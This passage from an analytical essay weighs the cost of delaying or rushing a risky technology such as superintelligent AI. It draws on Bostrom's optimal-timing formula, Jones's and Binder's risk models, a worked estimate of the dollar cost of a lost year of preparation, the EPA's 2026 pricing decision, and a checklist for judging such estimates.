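where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. The inequality holds for any x below about 97 percent. If the technology adds only 20 years of life, the limit falls to 33 percent.

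An average of this kind is a poor guide to what people would choose. As Bostrom acknowledges, few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. The 97 percent limit also compares launching now with never launching, whereas the practical choice is usually whether to launch now or later. For that choice, Bostrom assumes that safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. The best delay is

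t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where

- p is the chance of catastrophe if people launch today;
- r is the rate at which safety work reduces that chance;
- m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch;
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch.

If the formula gives a negative number, it is best to launch at once.

| Risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
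| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The death rate has a large effect on these delays. Bostrom sets the annual death rate, m₀, at 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent, to match the 40 years people have left. But 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.8 percent of the world's population. Most people alive today will die decades from now, so far fewer of them would die during a short delay than the model implies. With the actual death rate, the best delay for an initial risk of 20 percent and yearly progress of 10 percent rises from 8 months to about 11 years. It is somewhat shorter when the calculation includes the ageing of today's population.

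The best delay also depends on other assumptions. In the same case, discounting future years of life at 3 percent raises it from 8 months to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best delay falls to zero. Old or ill people have more reason to want an early launch than young, healthy people.

Bostrom's more detailed models assume that safety work goes fastest just after developers have a system they could launch, because they can then test the real thing. For many inputs, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years. This agrees with the view in *Slowing AI* that time is worth most near the end. But Bostrom lists ways a pause could do harm, such as by moving the work to less careful countries or by becoming permanent.

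Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, regards *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent. One reader of the paper's forum version objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom told another critic there that he does not claim that counting only existing people is the correct view, but thinks it could be one part of a more plausible one.

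### When those deaths belong in the estimate

Losing preparation time does not by itself delay anyone's cure, so an estimate of its cost should usually leave out the deaths that Bostrom counts. The estimate should include those deaths only if people have to postpone the technology to catch up on preparation.

Suppose losing a year of preparation would add half a percentage point to Americans' risk of death if the technology arrived on schedule, or an expected 1.7 million deaths. Postponing the launch by a year would give people time to finish preparing and avoid that added risk. But about 3 million Americans die each year, and some of those who died during the postponement would have lived if the technology had arrived on time. Even if cures spread slowly, the postponement would delay every later stage by a year, so the number of lives lost depends on the share of deaths the technology would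 eventually prevent.

If that share is above 57 percent, the postponement leads to more deaths than the extra risk does. If it is 10 percent, the postponement leads to 300,000 deaths and is clearly better. People might also catch up in less than a year if the last months before launch are as productive as Bostrom expects. A three-month postponement would lead to at most 750,000 deaths, so it is better than accepting the extra risk however good the cures are.

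People who start preparing late must either postpone the technology or go ahead before they are ready. The cost of the late start is the cost of the option they choose, not the sum of both. If they postpone, the deaths of those who die waiting count toward that cost, because earlier preparation would have made the postponement unnecessary. People usually cite such deaths as a reason to hurry, but the deaths can also be a reason to have prepared sooner.

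### If future generations count

Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. Jones accounts for this by adding one generation as large as the present population and counting each new life as worth twice an average living American's remaining life. This roughly triples the stakes and raises his best level of spending from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of output. With the full cost of spending included, the best level rises from zero to a few percent, so even this modest concern for future people is enough to justify some spending.

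There is no obvious place to stop adding generations. Adding ten would multiply the stakes by 21 and raise the cost of a half-point increase in risk to $357 trillion, about twelve years of American output. Nobody could pay that much, so the figure is of little use as a price, but it can still help rank ways of reducing the risk.

Whether it is worth postponing AI to catch up on preparation also depends on how much future generations count. If only existing people count, a one-year postponement has to reduce the risk from AI by up to about 0.8 percentage points to make up for the people who die in the meantime. If humanity's whole future counts far more than the present generation, those deaths matter much less, and the main drawback of waiting is the chance that some other disaster ends humanity first. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Damon Binder, 2021) weighs that chance against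 the risk from AI. If the chance of another such disaster were 0.1 percent a year, a one-year postponement would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from AI by just over 0.1 percentage points. The paper still finds that it can be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent.

These larger figures apply only to extinction or some other permanent loss. If a disaster killed millions but humanity recovered, most later generations would still exist.

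How much weight to give future people is an ethical question that surveys cannot settle. In the discussion of Bostrom's paper, one commenter cited a study by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked directly, did not regard extinction as uniquely bad. Another said that most people care strongly, if not very consistently, about the future of humanity. An analyst can give one figure for people alive today and another for what future generations would add.

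### One estimate worked to the end

The following illustrative estimate counts only Americans alive today and assumes that losing a year of preparation does not delay the technology's arrival.

1. The stakes are 340 million people at $10 million each, or $3,400 trillion.
2. The lost year raises their risk of death by 0.5 percentage points. Multiplying by the stakes gives $17 trillion, or $50,000 a person.
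3. There was a 30 percent chance that people would have used the year well. The expected loss is $5.1 trillion, or 510,000 lives.
4. Waiting saved $200 billion in preparation costs and avoided $100 billion of misdirected work. Subtracting this $300 billion leaves a net loss of $4.8 trillion.

The weakest input is the 0.5-point increase in risk from a lost year. If the increase were 0.05 points, the $17 trillion in the second step would become $1.7 trillion, and if it were 2 points, $68 trillion. Greenblatt's personal risk estimates average 6.8 points a year, above this range, but they include the effect of greater political will and are for AI takeover, which might not kill everyone.

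The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others as above.

| Input | Low value | High value | Net loss at low value | Net loss at high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in risk | 0.05 points | 2 points | $0.2 trillion | $20.1 trillion |
| Chance of using the year well | 10% | 60% | $1.4 trillion | $9.9 trillion |
| Value of a statistical life | $5 million | $14.2 million | $2.3 trillion | $6.9 trillion |
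| Gain from waiting | Nothing | $1 trillion | $5.1 trillion | $4.1 trillion |

The rise in risk changes the result by about $20 trillion, more than the other three inputs combined. An analyst who found a better value for a statistical life would still know little about the cost of the lost year.

It may be easier to estimate the break-even point. With the other inputs unchanged, waiting was the better choice only if the extra year would have reduced the risk by less than 0.03 points. Someone who can't tell whether the reduction would have been 0.05 or 2 points may still be confident that it would have been above 0.03, and so conclude that the delay did net harm. If nobody was likely to use the year, or preparing would have cost far more, the threshold would be higher and the conclusion less certain.

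### Whether to publish such an uncertain figure

One response to a range this wide is to publish no price, as the EPA chose to do in January 2026 for two air pollutants, ozone and fine particles. Hirji, in *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits*, quotes the agency as saying that its earlier figures had given the public "a false sense of precision". The agency said it would still consider health effects, but would not express them in dollars until it trusted its models.

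The EPA continued to count the cost to industry in dollars, but not the benefits to health. Experts told Vox, in a story republished as Mother Jones' *In the eyes of Trump's EPA, human health is now literally worthless* (2026), that this would probably lead to weaker rules. Under the previous administration, the agency had put the health benefits of its 2024 limits on fine particles at $46 billion by 2032, far more than the cost of complying. Joseph Goffman, who ran the EPA's air office under President Biden, told Hirji that the agency could have given a range instead, as it had before.

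Goffman's suggestion also applies to lost time. Preparing usually has a definite cost in somebody's budget, so if no figure is put on the cost of delay, people may treat it as zero. But "$5 trillion" on its own would imply false precision. "Between $0.2 trillion and $20 trillion, depending mainly on how much a year of work reduces the risk" is less memorable, but readers can see from it which number to question.

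### A checklist for judging an estimate

1. Which dates does it use? The count should start on the justified-action date, not with the first warning, and the estimate should cover a range of arrival dates.
2. What does it compare with the actual history? The comparison should be with an earlier start that people could realistically have made. If the estimator multiplies the stakes by the entire risk from the technology, the result is the cost of the danger, not the cost of the delay.
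3. What would people have done with the time? Look for specific work, people who could have done it, and a reason they could not do it equally well later. If the estimate gives no chance that they would have used the time, it has probably assumed they certainly would.
4. What did waiting gain? If the estimate leaves out the money saved and the mistakes avoided, ask what the preparation would have cost.
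5. Does it count anything twice? Common errors are adding the deaths from a riskier launch to the deaths from postponing it, blaming the same death on several delays, and applying the chance that the warning was false to a risk that already includes it.
6. How wide is the range, and which input is responsible for most of it? Try a tenth of the assumed change in risk, then four times as much. If the estimator gives only one figure, work out how small the change in risk would have to be for waiting to have been the better choice, and judge whether the true change could be that small.
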